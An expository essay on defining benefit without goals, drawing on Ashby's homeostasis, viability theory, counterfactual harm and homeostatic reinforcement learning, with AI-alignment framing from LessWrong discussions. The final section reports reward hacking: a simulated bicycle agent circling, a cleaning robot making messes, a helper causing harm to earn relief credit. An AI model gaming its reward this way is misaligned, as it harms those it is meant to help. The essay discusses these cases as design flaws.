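# Defining Benefit Without Goals: Homeostasis, Viability and the Free Energy Principle

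## What a definition of benefit without goals has to do

A goal-free definition of benefit specifies what is good for a system without first ascribing aims, desires or preferences to it. Most accounts of helping start with what someone wants and treat help as bringing it about. Goal-free definitions start with the system's condition, and their formal versions come from biology, control theory and the mathematical study of brains. One version counts a system as doing well while it stays within limits it can survive. Another measures how far variables such as temperature or blood sugar have moved from the values to which the body returns them. A third measures how improbable the system's condition is under a model of its usual life, an idea known mainly from the free energy principle, a theory about systems that persist.

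The need for such a definition came up in an online exchange in June 2020. Alex Flint had posted a short account on the forum LessWrong of the research agenda of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's laboratory at Berkeley. Researchers there study "assistance games", in which a machine has to work out what a human wants and then do it. Flint thought this was better than giving a machine a fixed objective at the start, but noticed that it still treats the human as having objectives. This is a problem for a machine that is supposed to assist a rainforest. The plants and animals in it spend much of their energy competing with one another, so it is hard to find a single set of objectives for the whole forest. Yet clearing the trees or releasing a synthetic pathogen plainly damages the forest, and preventing either protects it.

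Rohin Shah, who worked on the agenda, was not persuaded. "Help X", Shah replied, "only means something when you view X as pursuing some goal". "Help the rainforest" could mean "do what environmentalists want", but those goals belong to people. Flint offered more examples. Economic advice or military assistance can help a country without simply helping each citizen. An amoeba or a jellyfish may be another example, though Flint allowed that one might impute goals to those. A tree also seems easy to help, by bringing it water and nutrients, cleaning parasites off its bark and cutting away dead branches, and Flint questioned whether an individual tree really has goals.

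Shah answered that it does in the sense that matters. By default, a tree draws up water and produces fruit and seeds, which would not happen at random, and helping the tree means making it succeed more at those things. Shah also restated the claim in terms of "optimizing systems", a wider class than agents. Money and military power are useful for almost any goal, so one can give them to a country without knowing its goal. Flint still suspected that one can help a living thing directly, "without getting any agent concepts involved at all", but admitted to not knowing how.

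Both accounts count watering the tree as help, but for different reasons, and for some organisms those reasons lead to different verdicts. Many bamboos flower once, set seed and die. Flowering is a success if helping a plant means making it succeed at what it does by default, but a grave harm if helping means keeping the plant within survivable limits, because the plant dies.

Raemon, a reader of the exchange, worried that helping a human might make almost as little sense as helping a rainforest, since humans are not tidy agents either. Shah thought this worry was exaggerated. He argued that it should not be too hard to do some good for anything roughly like an agent and avoid massive harm, even without a formal definition of benefit. That is surely right when the helper is a neighbour, but it is less reassuring when the helper is a machine that maximizes a written-down quantity, because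 whatever the quantity leaves out gets no protection.

### The E. coli test

John Wentworth had set a harder version of the exercise in December 2018, in *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*. The reader plays the AI, zooms in on a slide of E. coli until four or five cells are in view, and has to satisfy the values of those particular cells by whatever method the reader would want an AI to use on humans.

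Wentworth argues that maximising the cells' reproduction serves the process of evolution rather than the cells, whose fixed dispositions only approximated reproductive fitness in some past environments. Wentworth also rejects the objection that bacteria have no consistent values and merely execute a few simple algorithms, because humans have no consistent values either.

The replies to the post cover most of the possible positions. One reader proposed keeping the cells alive and making sure they have food, which is a simple version of the survivable-limits measure. Another held that a correct function for computing a system's desires should be undefined for a bacterium, and that imagining a result only leads away from understanding the function. A third sketched a laboratory programme in which researchers would isolate each of the cell's one to four thousand kinds of protein, list what each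 does to the chemistry inside the cell, and keep the effects that ten or more proteins produce redundantly. They would then arrange those effects by cause and consequence, and treat the conditions with many causes but few further effects as the most likely final goals. That reader conceded that the culture would mutate faster than anyone could finish the list, and that the method assumes behaviour reflects values. But without the word "goal", the programme is a search for the quantities a cell holds steady, which is also how one would look for a goal-free definition.

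A definition of benefit also has to specify who the patient is, because five cells may need different things from the population they form. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* identifies the same ambiguity for species. Benefiting a species could mean supporting its survival and functioning as a species, or promoting the total welfare of its members. The paper defends a third reading, on which the good of a group is what benefits individuals taken together as part of it. Flint's country and rainforest raise the same ambiguity.

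The most serious objection to Wentworth's test of alignment methods was that humans differ from bacteria in a way that matters. A person can consider slightly wiser versions of themselves, say which seem right, and answer questions, but there is no way to begin this process with E. coli. The objection has force against the test, because a method that relies on asking people may work well for people. But such a method can't help with the bacterium, or with anyone else who cannot be asked.

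### Who cannot be asked

Unconscious patients and newborn infants cannot say what they want. A doctor treating them monitors temperature, oxygen and blood pressure without first needing a theory of their desires. Animals cannot tell us what they want either, and plants may have no feelings to report. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical literature, lists the lack of verbal self-report among the difficulties of measuring animal well-being, along with uncertainty about which species feel anything.

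Philosophers already recognize this kind of value. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes what is "good for" someone from other kinds of goodness. The serenity of a Vermeer, for example, is a good feature of the painting but is not good for it. The entry deliberately allows that a plant's life can be good for the plant. It also sorts theories of well-being into three families, based on pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of objective goods. A goal-free definition cannot rest on desires, and it cannot rest on pleasure if it is to cover trees. That leaves something like an objective list, which raises the awkward question of where its items come from.

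Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, makes the project more plausible by distinguishing having an interest in something from being interested in it. The balance of microbes in a person's gut matters to how well that person fares, even if they have never thought about it. If so, it is at least not absurd to say that the condition of a tree's roots matters to how well the tree fares. The usual view in philosophy, however, is that nothing can matter to a thing that has no conscious experience.

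People who can speak present a different problem because their goals conflict and change. Shah granted that changing preferences are hard to model, and that the standard mathematical form of an assistance game wrongly gives the human one fixed reward function. A measure of someone's physical condition stays the same when they change their mind, but it may miss most of what they care about.

According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), any system that has outputs can be understood as if it were pursuing a goal. Even a falling rock can be described as having the goal of reaching the ground. To pick out the systems that meaningfully have goals, an observer must bring in a further principle from outside, and different principles give different answers. A definition of benefit based on goals therefore depends on the observer's choice of principle. This is a reason to look for a definition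 that avoids goals, but that definition would still involve an outside choice, because someone has to decide which variables to measure.

### Benefit as a comparison

An action benefits something if it leaves that thing better off than it would otherwise have been, so every measure of benefit needs a baseline. A high score alone doesn't show that an action helped. For example, a healthy tree that nobody touches would score well even though nobody has helped it.

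Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a formula. Let U be a number for how well things go for the person, and choose a default action, such as giving no treatment. Then

benefit = average of max(0, U with the action − U under the default)

harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U with the action)

The "max" stops a loss in one case from cancelling a gain in another. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival rates alone cannot distinguish the two treatments. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while treatment 1's harm is zero. Treatment 2's benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and treatment 1's is 0.6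 × 0.5 = 0.3. For both, benefit minus harm is 0.3, the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

In this formula, U stands for the user's preferences, so the definition as written depends on goals. But the same comparison works with a different score in place of U, such as one that measures how close a body is to its normal temperature. The three goal-free measures are candidates to replace U.

The baseline is also disputed. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the standard account, on which an event harms someone overall if they would have been better off in the closest possible world without it. In a test case from Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Hanna argues that whether Batman harmed Robin or merely failed to benefit him depends on how close Batman was to handing them over. If Batman changed his mind for selfish reasons, his intention was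 probably shaky and Robin might never have got the clubs. If the Joker raised a doubt that could easily have failed to persuade Batman, the change of mind did harm Robin slightly.

Pre-emption is a worse problem for the simple comparison. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the comparison finds no harm in the heart attack. It misses benefits in the same way. If a neighbour waters a dry tree an hour before the sprinklers come on, the tree ends up in about the same condition as it would have without the neighbour's help. The paper's solution is a causal model with separate variables for the two ways of dying, so that one can trace which of them actually operated. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) raises a stranger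 problem. If physical processes are fundamentally chancy, there may be no fact about exactly what would have happened otherwise, and on the standard treatment the value of any event then ranges from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. The standard account can avoid this only by adopting a theory of counterfactuals that allows one to ignore freakish alternatives, and the paper argues that this option has problems too.

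Definitions that use goals face all of these difficulties too. A working answer is to name the default each time (no treatment, a placebo, ordinary care) and average over the outcomes it would probably have led to, though the result is only as good as the model used to estimate the probabilities.

### A small mammal, and some vocabulary

A hypothetical small mammal has a normal core temperature of 37 °C and can survive with one anywhere from 18 to 42 °C. During an infection it runs a fever of 39 °C, and when food is short it goes into torpor, a regulated energy-saving state, at 22 °C. These figures are illustrative.

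The animal's *state* is the list of values that describe it at a moment. Its *state space* is the set of all the states it could be in. If temperature is the only value, the state is one number, the space is a line, and the survivable range is a stretch of that line. If we also include the animal's fat reserve, the space becomes a plane, and a day in the animal's life traces a path on it.

The number of variables a definition includes affects what it counts as a benefit. An animal in torpor and an animal freezing to death can both have a body temperature of 22 °C. They differ in *feedback*, the arrangement in which an effect acts back on its own cause. When body temperature falls, nerves detect the fall, the muscles shiver, and the temperature rises again. This loop still runs in torpor, around a lower temperature, but has failed in the freezing animal. Warming the freezing animal to 37 °C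 saves its life, while warming the torpid one may burn fat that it needed for the rest of the winter. A measure that includes only temperature cannot distinguish between these two interventions.

A *probability distribution* gives each possible state a number, its probability, and these numbers add up to 1. For this mammal, most of the probability would lie near 37 °C, with a smaller peak around 22 °C, a little at 39 °C and almost none at 18 °C or 42 °C.

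In the technical sense, the *surprise* of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it, and does not refer to a feeling. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. With logarithms to base 2, heads has a surprise of −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15, and tails has a surprise of −log₂ 0.1, about 3.3. Taking the logarithm means that the surprises of independent events add, because their probabilities multiply, so two tails in a row have a surprise of about 6.6. Surprise also depends on the model. If the model treats the coin as fair, tails has a surprise of exactly 1. For the mammal, surprise is low at a body temperature of 37 °C and very high at 18 °C, provided the model describes this mammal and not, for example, a lizard.

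### Five tests

A goal-free definition that deserves the name should pass these tests.

1. It ranks the clear cases correctly. Watering a tree in a drought should come out above leaving it dry, and sheltering a freezing mammal above walking past. Fever is a useful trap here, since 39 °C is a departure from normal that may be part of how the animal recovers.

2. Someone can find its numbers, and can do so without asking what the system wants. For a mammal's temperature limits this looks feasible. For a rainforest it is much less clear what one would measure, and if the investigator fills the gap with a personal view of what a forest should be like, the goals have come back in under the investigator's name.

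3. It does not give top marks to a dark room. A system that had only to keep surprise low might do best in an empty, unchanging place, and the other measures have their own version of this: a sedated mammal in an incubator at exactly 37 °C. In the E. coli discussion one reader accepted a similar result for mice, arguing that the way to satisfy a mouse's values is almost certainly "wireheading", that is, producing the rewarding experience directly, since a mouse has no preferences about the world beyond its experiences. Most people would not call that helping a mouse.

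4. It survives growth and change. A seedling that stayed in its present state for ever would be a failure as a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a live dispute over whether a single account of well-being fits every creature, or whether children and adults, or humans and other animals, need different ones. A formula whose numbers vary from one life stage to the next might offer a middle way, if there is a principled rule for changing the numbers.

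5. It excludes things that cannot be benefited. Ordinary speech is no guide. Georg Henrik von Wright, in the Gifford Lectures' *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, puts medicine for the sick and rain for the crops alongside lubrication for the car and a king's reign for a country. Bruckner takes "oil changes are good for the engine" to be shorthand for keeping the engine fit for the purpose that people built it to serve. It matters as much to the engine whether it gets its oil, Bruckner writes, as it does to a rock whether a hammer shatters it. Not everyone accepts this: John Basl and Ronald Sandler are willing to count artifacts as having a good of their own. The hard case for the formal measures is a heating system with a thermostat, which has a target temperature, a feedback loop and a normal range, just as the mammal does.

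## Defining benefit as staying within survivable limits

The simplest replacement for U is a survival score, which is 1 if the system stays alive and 0 if it does not. Using it requires a list of what has to stay within which limits, and W. Ross Ashby gave a method for making this list in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still produce behaviour that suits the animal, so he needed a definition of survival that did not depend on anyone's opinion. He remarked that a live horse and a dead one "fetch quite different prices in the market", so the difference ought to be definable.

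### Essential variables

For an animal to stay alive, certain variables must stay within physiological limits. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. The variables that matter for survival, which Ashby called the *essential variables*, are also closely linked. If a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. To find the essential variables, an investigator starts members of a species from many different states and observes what follows. Large changes in inessential variables have passing effects, while large changes in essential ones lead to growing deviations, until the animal has turned into something very different from what it was. The investigator doesn't need to know what the animal wants. The method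 ranks variables roughly by importance rather than dividing them cleanly into two groups, which was enough for Ashby's purposes.

Ashby defined behaviour as *adaptive* if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. He rejected defining it as behaviour that "responds correctly to a stimulus", because "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. One of his examples is blood glucose, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns stored glycogen into glucose, and the animal gets hungry. When it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, the liver takes glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys excrete some of the rest. Learned behaviour fits the same definition. A kitten that walks into the fire, or sits so far away that it stays cold, is not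 yet adapted to it, whereas an experienced cat moves back when the fire flares and closer when it burns low. Ashby even went through the parts of a motor car in this way, noting that the roof keeps the passengers dry and the brakes keep the stress on their bones within bounds.

Ashby also asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse showed better adapted behaviour than Archimedes did. He said the question is not easily answered, and claimed only that survival is the proper measure for primitive organisms, leaving aside behaviour that serves reproduction. He did not offer survival as a full account of what is good for a person.

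### The viability kernel

An animal can be within its limits now and have no way of staying there. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing in 1976, deals with this difference. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, put its starting point in one line:

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K, for all t ≥ 0

Here x(t) is the system's state at time t, x′(t) is how fast and in what direction the state is changing, and ∈ means "belongs to". K is the *viable set*, the states in which the system is still alive or intact. F(x) is the set of changes possible from state x. It usually has more than one member because the system, or whoever steers it, can choose between different actions, called *controls*.

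The *viability kernel* is the set of states in K from which at least one course of events stays in K forever. For each state, a "regulation map" lists the controls that govern such a course. The stricter *invariance kernel* contains only the states from which every possible course stays in K.

If a system starts outside the viability kernel, no choice of controls can keep it within its limits forever. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) maps the kernel for a lake beside a farm. From states outside it, either the lake becomes eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients) or the farming becomes unsustainable, even under the most severe control.

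In a toy example, an animal burns 1 unit of energy an hour, whether it walks or rests, and dies when it has none left. Food is h hours' walk away, and once there the animal can eat as much as it needs. If e is the animal's energy, the viable set is every state with e greater than zero. The walk uses h units, so the animal reaches the food alive only if e is greater than h, and the kernel is the set of states where this holds.

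The difference e − h is the animal's spare energy. Walking towards the food leaves it unchanged, because e and h fall together. Resting uses up one spare unit an hour, and walking away uses up two. With 4 units and food 3 hours away, the animal can rest for a little under an hour and still reach the food. With 2 units and food 3 hours away, it cannot survive long enough to reach the food, although it will stay within Ashby's limits for the next two hours. Giving it 2 more units would move it into the kernel, and so would moving the food to within an hour's walk, which changes only the animal's surroundings.

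### A formula for benefit

The kernel sorts states into those with a future and those without, but most real dangers are matters of probability. So the benefit of an action can be defined as the fall in the probability of leaving the viable set within a stated time T:

benefit = P(leaves K within T, without help) − P(leaves K within T, with help)

This is the earlier comparison with U set to 1 for a system that stays in K throughout and 0 for one that does not. It gives benefit minus harm, so it cannot distinguish the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare. Telling them apart requires keeping benefit and harm separate.

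Without help, the doomed animal dies after 2 hours, so its probability of leaving K is 1 for any T of 2 hours or more. If it uses the gift of 2 units to walk straight to the food, the probability with help is 0 and the benefit is 1. Being in the kernel means that at least one path stays within K, but the animal may not take it. If there is a 30% chance that it delays until the gift runs out, its probability of leaving K within a day is 0.3 and the benefit is 0.7.

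The choice of T can change the score from 0 to 1. Over one hour the gift scores 0, because the animal would have survived that long without it. A gift of half a unit only postpones death from 2 hours to 2½, so it is useless in the long run. But with T at 2¼ hours it scores 1, the same as the gift that saves the animal's life.

### Norms from a simulated cell

The definitions so far need someone outside the organism to supply the limits. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) tried to derive them from how the organism itself works. They also objected that a rigid boundary makes failure all-or-nothing and so doesn't account for an organism that is in trouble but can recover.

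Their model cell contains a chemical A, which stands for its whole metabolism, and takes in food F. A turns food into more of itself and also breaks down spontaneously. With their constants, the concentration of A changes at the rate

−0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

The middle term is growth, the last is decay, and the first is the growth reaction running backwards, which stops A from increasing without limit. If food stays at 1.4, A settles at either 7.57, where the cell is alive, or 0, where it is dead, with a tipping point at about 1.76. If food stays below about 1.1, there is no living equilibrium and every cell eventually dies. The modellers chose the chemistry, and these boundaries follow from it rather than being set by hand.

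The boundaries divide the living states into three regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if conditions stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it will die unless the food supply improves. In the *terminal* region, it is still alive, but no improvement can save it, perhaps because food cannot cross its membrane fast enough. Barandiaran and Egbert define a *normative field*, which gives, for each precarious state, the smallest constant increase in food that would return the cell to the viable region in time. A cell with little A and little food needs a large increase, while one with plenty of A needs only a small one because it has longer to recover. The field therefore measures degrees of need by how much more food a helper would have to provide.

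They then let the cell swim through a patch of food. Like E. coli, it ran straight while the concentration rose and tumbled in a random direction when it fell. One cell headed the right way too late and died, while another survived despite going the wrong way twice. Behaviour counts as following the norm if its effect correlates positively with the normative field, so a cell can follow the norm and still die. Barandiaran has since used the field to grade faults in an organism's parts, distinguishing parts that push in the right direction too slowly from parts that don't push in the right direction at all. The same distinction would be useful for grading helpers, since giving an organism too little food is a different failure from giving it poison.

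Some precarious cells can save themselves by swimming. The others are in what Barandiaran and Egbert call the *futile* region, where nothing the cell does can save it. The animal with 2 units of energy and food 3 hours away is in the futile region but not the terminal one, because it could still survive if it were given food.

Not everyone agrees that any of this should be called a "norm". Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue that dispositions explain some living processes better than norms do, and that attributing norms to creatures without a social life is paradoxical. If they are right, we can still use the field to work out how much food would keep the cell alive, but not to conclude that the cell ought to have it. Barrett's objection that norms drawn from viability conditions are "purely proscriptive" matters more for a definition of benefit. Such norms rule out dying but don't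 prescribe any way of living, and in the model the normative field is indeed zero throughout the viable region.

### Optimizing systems and their basins

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, from the same month as the exchange with Shah, describes a system by where it tends to go rather than by what it has to avoid. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a much larger basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley is a simple example. A team of builders is a more robust one, because if someone removes a few walls at night, the builders will put them back in the morning. Bouncing billiard balls do not qualify, since moving one changes where they all come to rest.

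The definition also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules inside a bottle. The molecules stay within a set, as viability requires, but this target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out doesn't tend to return. A tree qualifies. Its basin includes every arrangement that contains a living tree, from a seed onwards, and its target set is the many shapes a full-grown tree could have. Cutting off a branch changes which of these shapes the tree will reach, and a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk. The target set may be an unstated goal, but we can identify it by watching trees grow.

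In Flint's terms, a system dies when it goes beyond the rim of its basin. This suggests that helping a system means widening its basin, so that it can recover from disturbances that would otherwise kill it. Feeding a hungry animal moves it away from the rim, while giving it a second source of food widens the basin. Vaccinating a healthy animal also widens the basin, since it may make no noticeable difference until an infection arrives.

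The width of a basin is harder to measure. Flint imagines adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. The robot can lift the ball over barriers that would have stopped it, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance. But a tiny change to the robot's memory could now disable it, or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. A garden that comes to depend on an automatic sprinkler is in a similar position. Deciding whether such a basin has become wider overall requires weighting the disturbances, and the obvious weights are their probabilities. This gives the probability of crossing the rim, which leads back to the earlier formula. Flint's version is most useful when nobody knows the probabilities but a change clearly adds protection without taking any away.

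### Fever, torpor and the pen

The hypothetical mammal is inside the viable set whether it is healthy, feverish or torpid, so a membership test gives the same result for all three states. This is partly an advantage, because a helper using the test has no reason to cool the fever or wake the torpid animal. But the test also can't distinguish a flourishing animal from a miserable one. The kernel can't either, because every control is viable in its interior (*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*).

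The probability formula can rank some of these states by their effect on survival. If the fever helps to clear an infection, it lowers the risk of death and so counts as beneficial. But the formula assigns zero benefit to anything that doesn't affect survival, such as treating a painful tooth that would not have shortened the animal's life.

The formula also favours confinement whenever confinement prolongs survival. Suppose a free animal has a 30% chance of dying within a year, and the same animal in a pen, with a vet and plenty of food, has a 5% chance. Penning it scores 0.25, whatever life in the pen is like. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), which classifies the states of managed systems, illustrates a "shelter" with a nest where ducklings need not swim and can stay for ever without effort. The nest scores very well by this measure, although it is a poor place for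 a duck to live. Ashby's example of the motor car has a similar problem. He compared driving with walking, but staying at home would protect the passengers' bones better than either.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to require a margin, so that a system scores better the further it is from its limits, but taken literally this gives absurd results. With limits of 18 and 42 °C, the mammal would score better at 22 °C, 4 degrees from the nearest limit, than at 39 °C, 3 degrees from it. It would score best at 30 °C, which is 12 degrees from both limits, while 37 °C is only 5 degrees from the upper one. A helper would therefore have a reason to chill a healthy animal.

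It is better to measure the margin by the disturbances a system can withstand. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines a robust kernel as the states from which some strategy keeps the system within its constraints under every scenario in a given set. If the hungry animal's walk might take up to 2 hours longer than expected, its robust kernel is every state with energy greater than h + 2. The gift of 2 units, which left it with 4 units and food 3 hours away, is then no longer enough. But someone has to choose the scenarios, and if they include arbitrarily long delays, no state away from the food is safe. Requiring wide margins also strengthens the case for the pen, where fewer things can go wrong.

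Using a longer time horizon helps deal with gifts that only postpone death. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines a finite-horizon kernel as the set of states from which some choice of controls keeps the system in K up to a stated time. The animal with 2 units and food 3 hours away is in the one-hour kernel but not the three-hour one. A finite-horizon kernel generally includes some states from which the system must eventually leave K. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) shows how such kernels approximate the true one from above.

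But a longer horizon requires predictions further ahead, and for mortal creatures a long enough horizon reduces every benefit to zero. A mammal will die within 500 years with or without help, so any help has zero benefit over that period, and the mammal's viability kernel over infinite time is empty. The same difficulty arises in Flint's essay, since any sealed system eventually runs down, and one of the essay's suggestions is to judge the system only up to a time T. Adding up the reduction in the probability of death by T over all values of T avoids having to pick one. The total is the average increase in lifespan, which is a sensible quantity but counts only longer life as a benefit.

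The remaining fix is to include more variables, such as the fat reserve and the working feedback loop that distinguish torpor from freezing. One drawback is the extra computation. Finding a viability kernel is already "not an easy task in general", according to *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020). A simple method that divides each variable into 100 steps must check 10,000 states with two variables and ten billion with five. Special assumptions about the system can reduce the work if they are true of the animal.

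Someone also has to justify the new limits. To rule out the pen, one could add a minimum for the distance the animal roams each day. Ashby's procedure would not supply that minimum if the penned animal stays healthy, because nothing in the animal's body runs out of control. The number would have to come from somebody's view of how such an animal should live. The lake and farm model also includes a choice of this kind. Its constraints protect the farmers' activity as well as the water because the people who built the model decided that both mattered.

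## Defining benefit as closeness to set-points

A body regulates itself more tightly than Ashby's limits require. The hypothetical mammal can survive at 30 °C, but unless it is in torpor, it will start shivering long before it gets that cold. A definition of benefit can therefore score the animal by how far it is from the values its body returns to. This score changes with every degree, so relieving a mild chill counts as a benefit even if the chill would never have killed the animal.

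### The internal environment and the feedback loop

The idea goes back to the French physiologist Claude Bernard. *Claude Bernard's route to the isolation of glycogen* recounts his view that an animal lives in two environments, an external one around the organism and an internal one in which its tissues live. Bernard called the constancy of the internal environment the condition for a free and independent life. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that the stability comes first and makes the free life possible. The American physiologist Walter Cannon later coined the word "homeostasis" for the processes that maintain this stability. He built it from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because internal conditions vary within a range.

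*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) divides a feedback loop, such as the one that makes a cold mammal shiver, into five parts.

1. Sensors in the skin and the brain register its temperature.
2. Some mechanism supplies the set-point, here 37 °C.
3. An error detector compares the two.
4. A controller turns the error into commands.
5. Effectors carry them out: muscles shiver, and blood vessels in the skin narrow.

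Engineers call this *negative* feedback because the response opposes the change that triggered it. It runs all the time, not only in emergencies.

A car's cruise control has the same five parts, but its set-point is the speed the driver wants, whereas nobody chose 37 °C for the mammal. Modell and colleagues note that in most cases physiologists don't know what produces the set-point signal, only that the body behaves as though there were one. A goal-free definition can work with this because it requires only the set-point's value, not someone who wants it, although finding that value is a separate problem.

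The five parts also help us decide which variables to include. Blood pressure qualifies because the body has sensors for it, but heart rate is excluded because no sensor measures it and the body changes it as needed to keep blood pressure steady. Keeping a running animal's heart at its resting rate would therefore not count as helping it.

### The drive, and benefit as its reduction

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the regulated variables, and let h₁*, h₂* and so on be their set-points. The *drive* is a weighted distance between the two:

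D = w₁(h₁ − h₁*)² + w₂(h₂ − h₂*)² + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on fix how much each variable counts. Squaring makes every term positive and makes one large deviation worse than several small ones. The drive is zero when every variable is at its set-point, so −D can take the place of U in the comparison from earlier:

benefit = D without help − D with help

Benefit is measured against what would have happened otherwise, not against the animal's earlier state. Suppose the mammal is at 35 °C and falling. In an hour it will be at 33 °C without a blanket and 34 °C with one. With temperature as the only variable and a weight of 1, its drive rises from 4 to 9 under the blanket, so it ends up worse off than it began. Without the blanket its drive would have risen to 16, so the benefit is 16 − 9 = 7.

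### Reward as a fall in drive

Before-and-after comparisons matter in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The designer normally just stipulates what counts as reward. In psychology this leads to a circle, since animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, break the circle by starting from the body. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, state the rule compactly:

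r = β(D now − D next)

Here r is the reward for one step and β is a positive number that sets its scale. Food is rewarding when an animal is hungry because it lowers the drive, but punishing when the animal is already full because it pushes the body past the set-point.

An agent that cares about the future adds up its rewards, usually multiplying each by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. With β = 1, and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, the total is

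(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁ comes in once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂, and so on down the line. So

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can get more reward only by making the discounted sum of later drives smaller. Seeking reward and staying near the set-points are therefore the same task, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main result. Their proof covers paths that end at the set-point, but the algebra also works for an endless path if the drive stays bounded.

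The result holds only if γ is less than 1. Otherwise the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward is the first drive minus the last. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk with fixed start and end points, in which every climb is offset by a descent. For example, an animal's drive might fall from 4 straight to 0, or rise to 9 first. Without discounting, the total reward is 4 on both routes. With γ = 0.9, it is still 4 on the direct route but −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1 on the detour.

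Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable. That holds only if reward is a *change* in drive. If an agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, its total reward would depend on the route it took to the set-point, even without discounting.

### What the model explains about animals

Keramati and Gutkin used a more general distance than the sum of squares. It raises each deviation to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root, where n > m > 1. From this they derived several familiar facts. Food is more rewarding when the portion is larger or the animal is hungrier. Animals prefer a steady supply to a risky one with the same average, because rare large deviations are worse than frequent small ones. One need also suppresses another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

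The model also accounts for actions that look pointless at the time. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue each time. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learn to do this too, because it reduces the total deviation later. Their set-point stays fixed, whereas theories of allostasis explain such behaviour by a change in the set-point.

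Two other cases matter more for a definition of benefit, because in them what an animal works for differs from what its body needs. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a key for water. When a new key delivered the water into their mouths, they switched to it and stopped once they had drunk enough. When the new key sent the same amount directly into their stomachs, they never adopted it, although water quenches thirst equally well by either route. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation is that animals estimate the effect of food and water from taste and smell. A helper who judged benefit by what the animals worked for would think the stomach water worthless, even though it reduces the drive as much as water taken by mouth.

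By this measure, over-eating harms an animal even when it eats eagerly. To model very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin added to the reward a bonus unrelated to need, and their simulated animals then settled at a level above the set-point. The last mouthfuls are harmful because they raise the drive.

However, a distance that predicts motivation well may be a poor measure of benefit. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that cuts a food deficit from 2 units to 1 lowers the drive by 3. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, the same meal lowers it by less than 0.5. That may describe how little a parched animal cares about food, but the meal nourishes it just as much. A weighted sum avoids this problem because each need contributes separately.

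### Helpers who cause the trouble they relieve

Suppose a helper gains reward when another creature's drive falls and loses the same amount when it rises. If the helper pushes a healthy animal's drive from 0 to 9 and then brings it back to 0, it loses 9 and gains 9, so without discounting the cycle earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the gain is worth only 8.1 because it comes one step later, and the helper has a net loss of 0.9. In both cases, the helper has no incentive to start the cycle.

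This protection disappears if the helper gets credit for relief but no penalty for harm. The helper then earns 8.1 from the same cycle and can repeat it for as long as the animal survives. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which the same problem arose. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not punishing it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and may therefore make messes to clean up.

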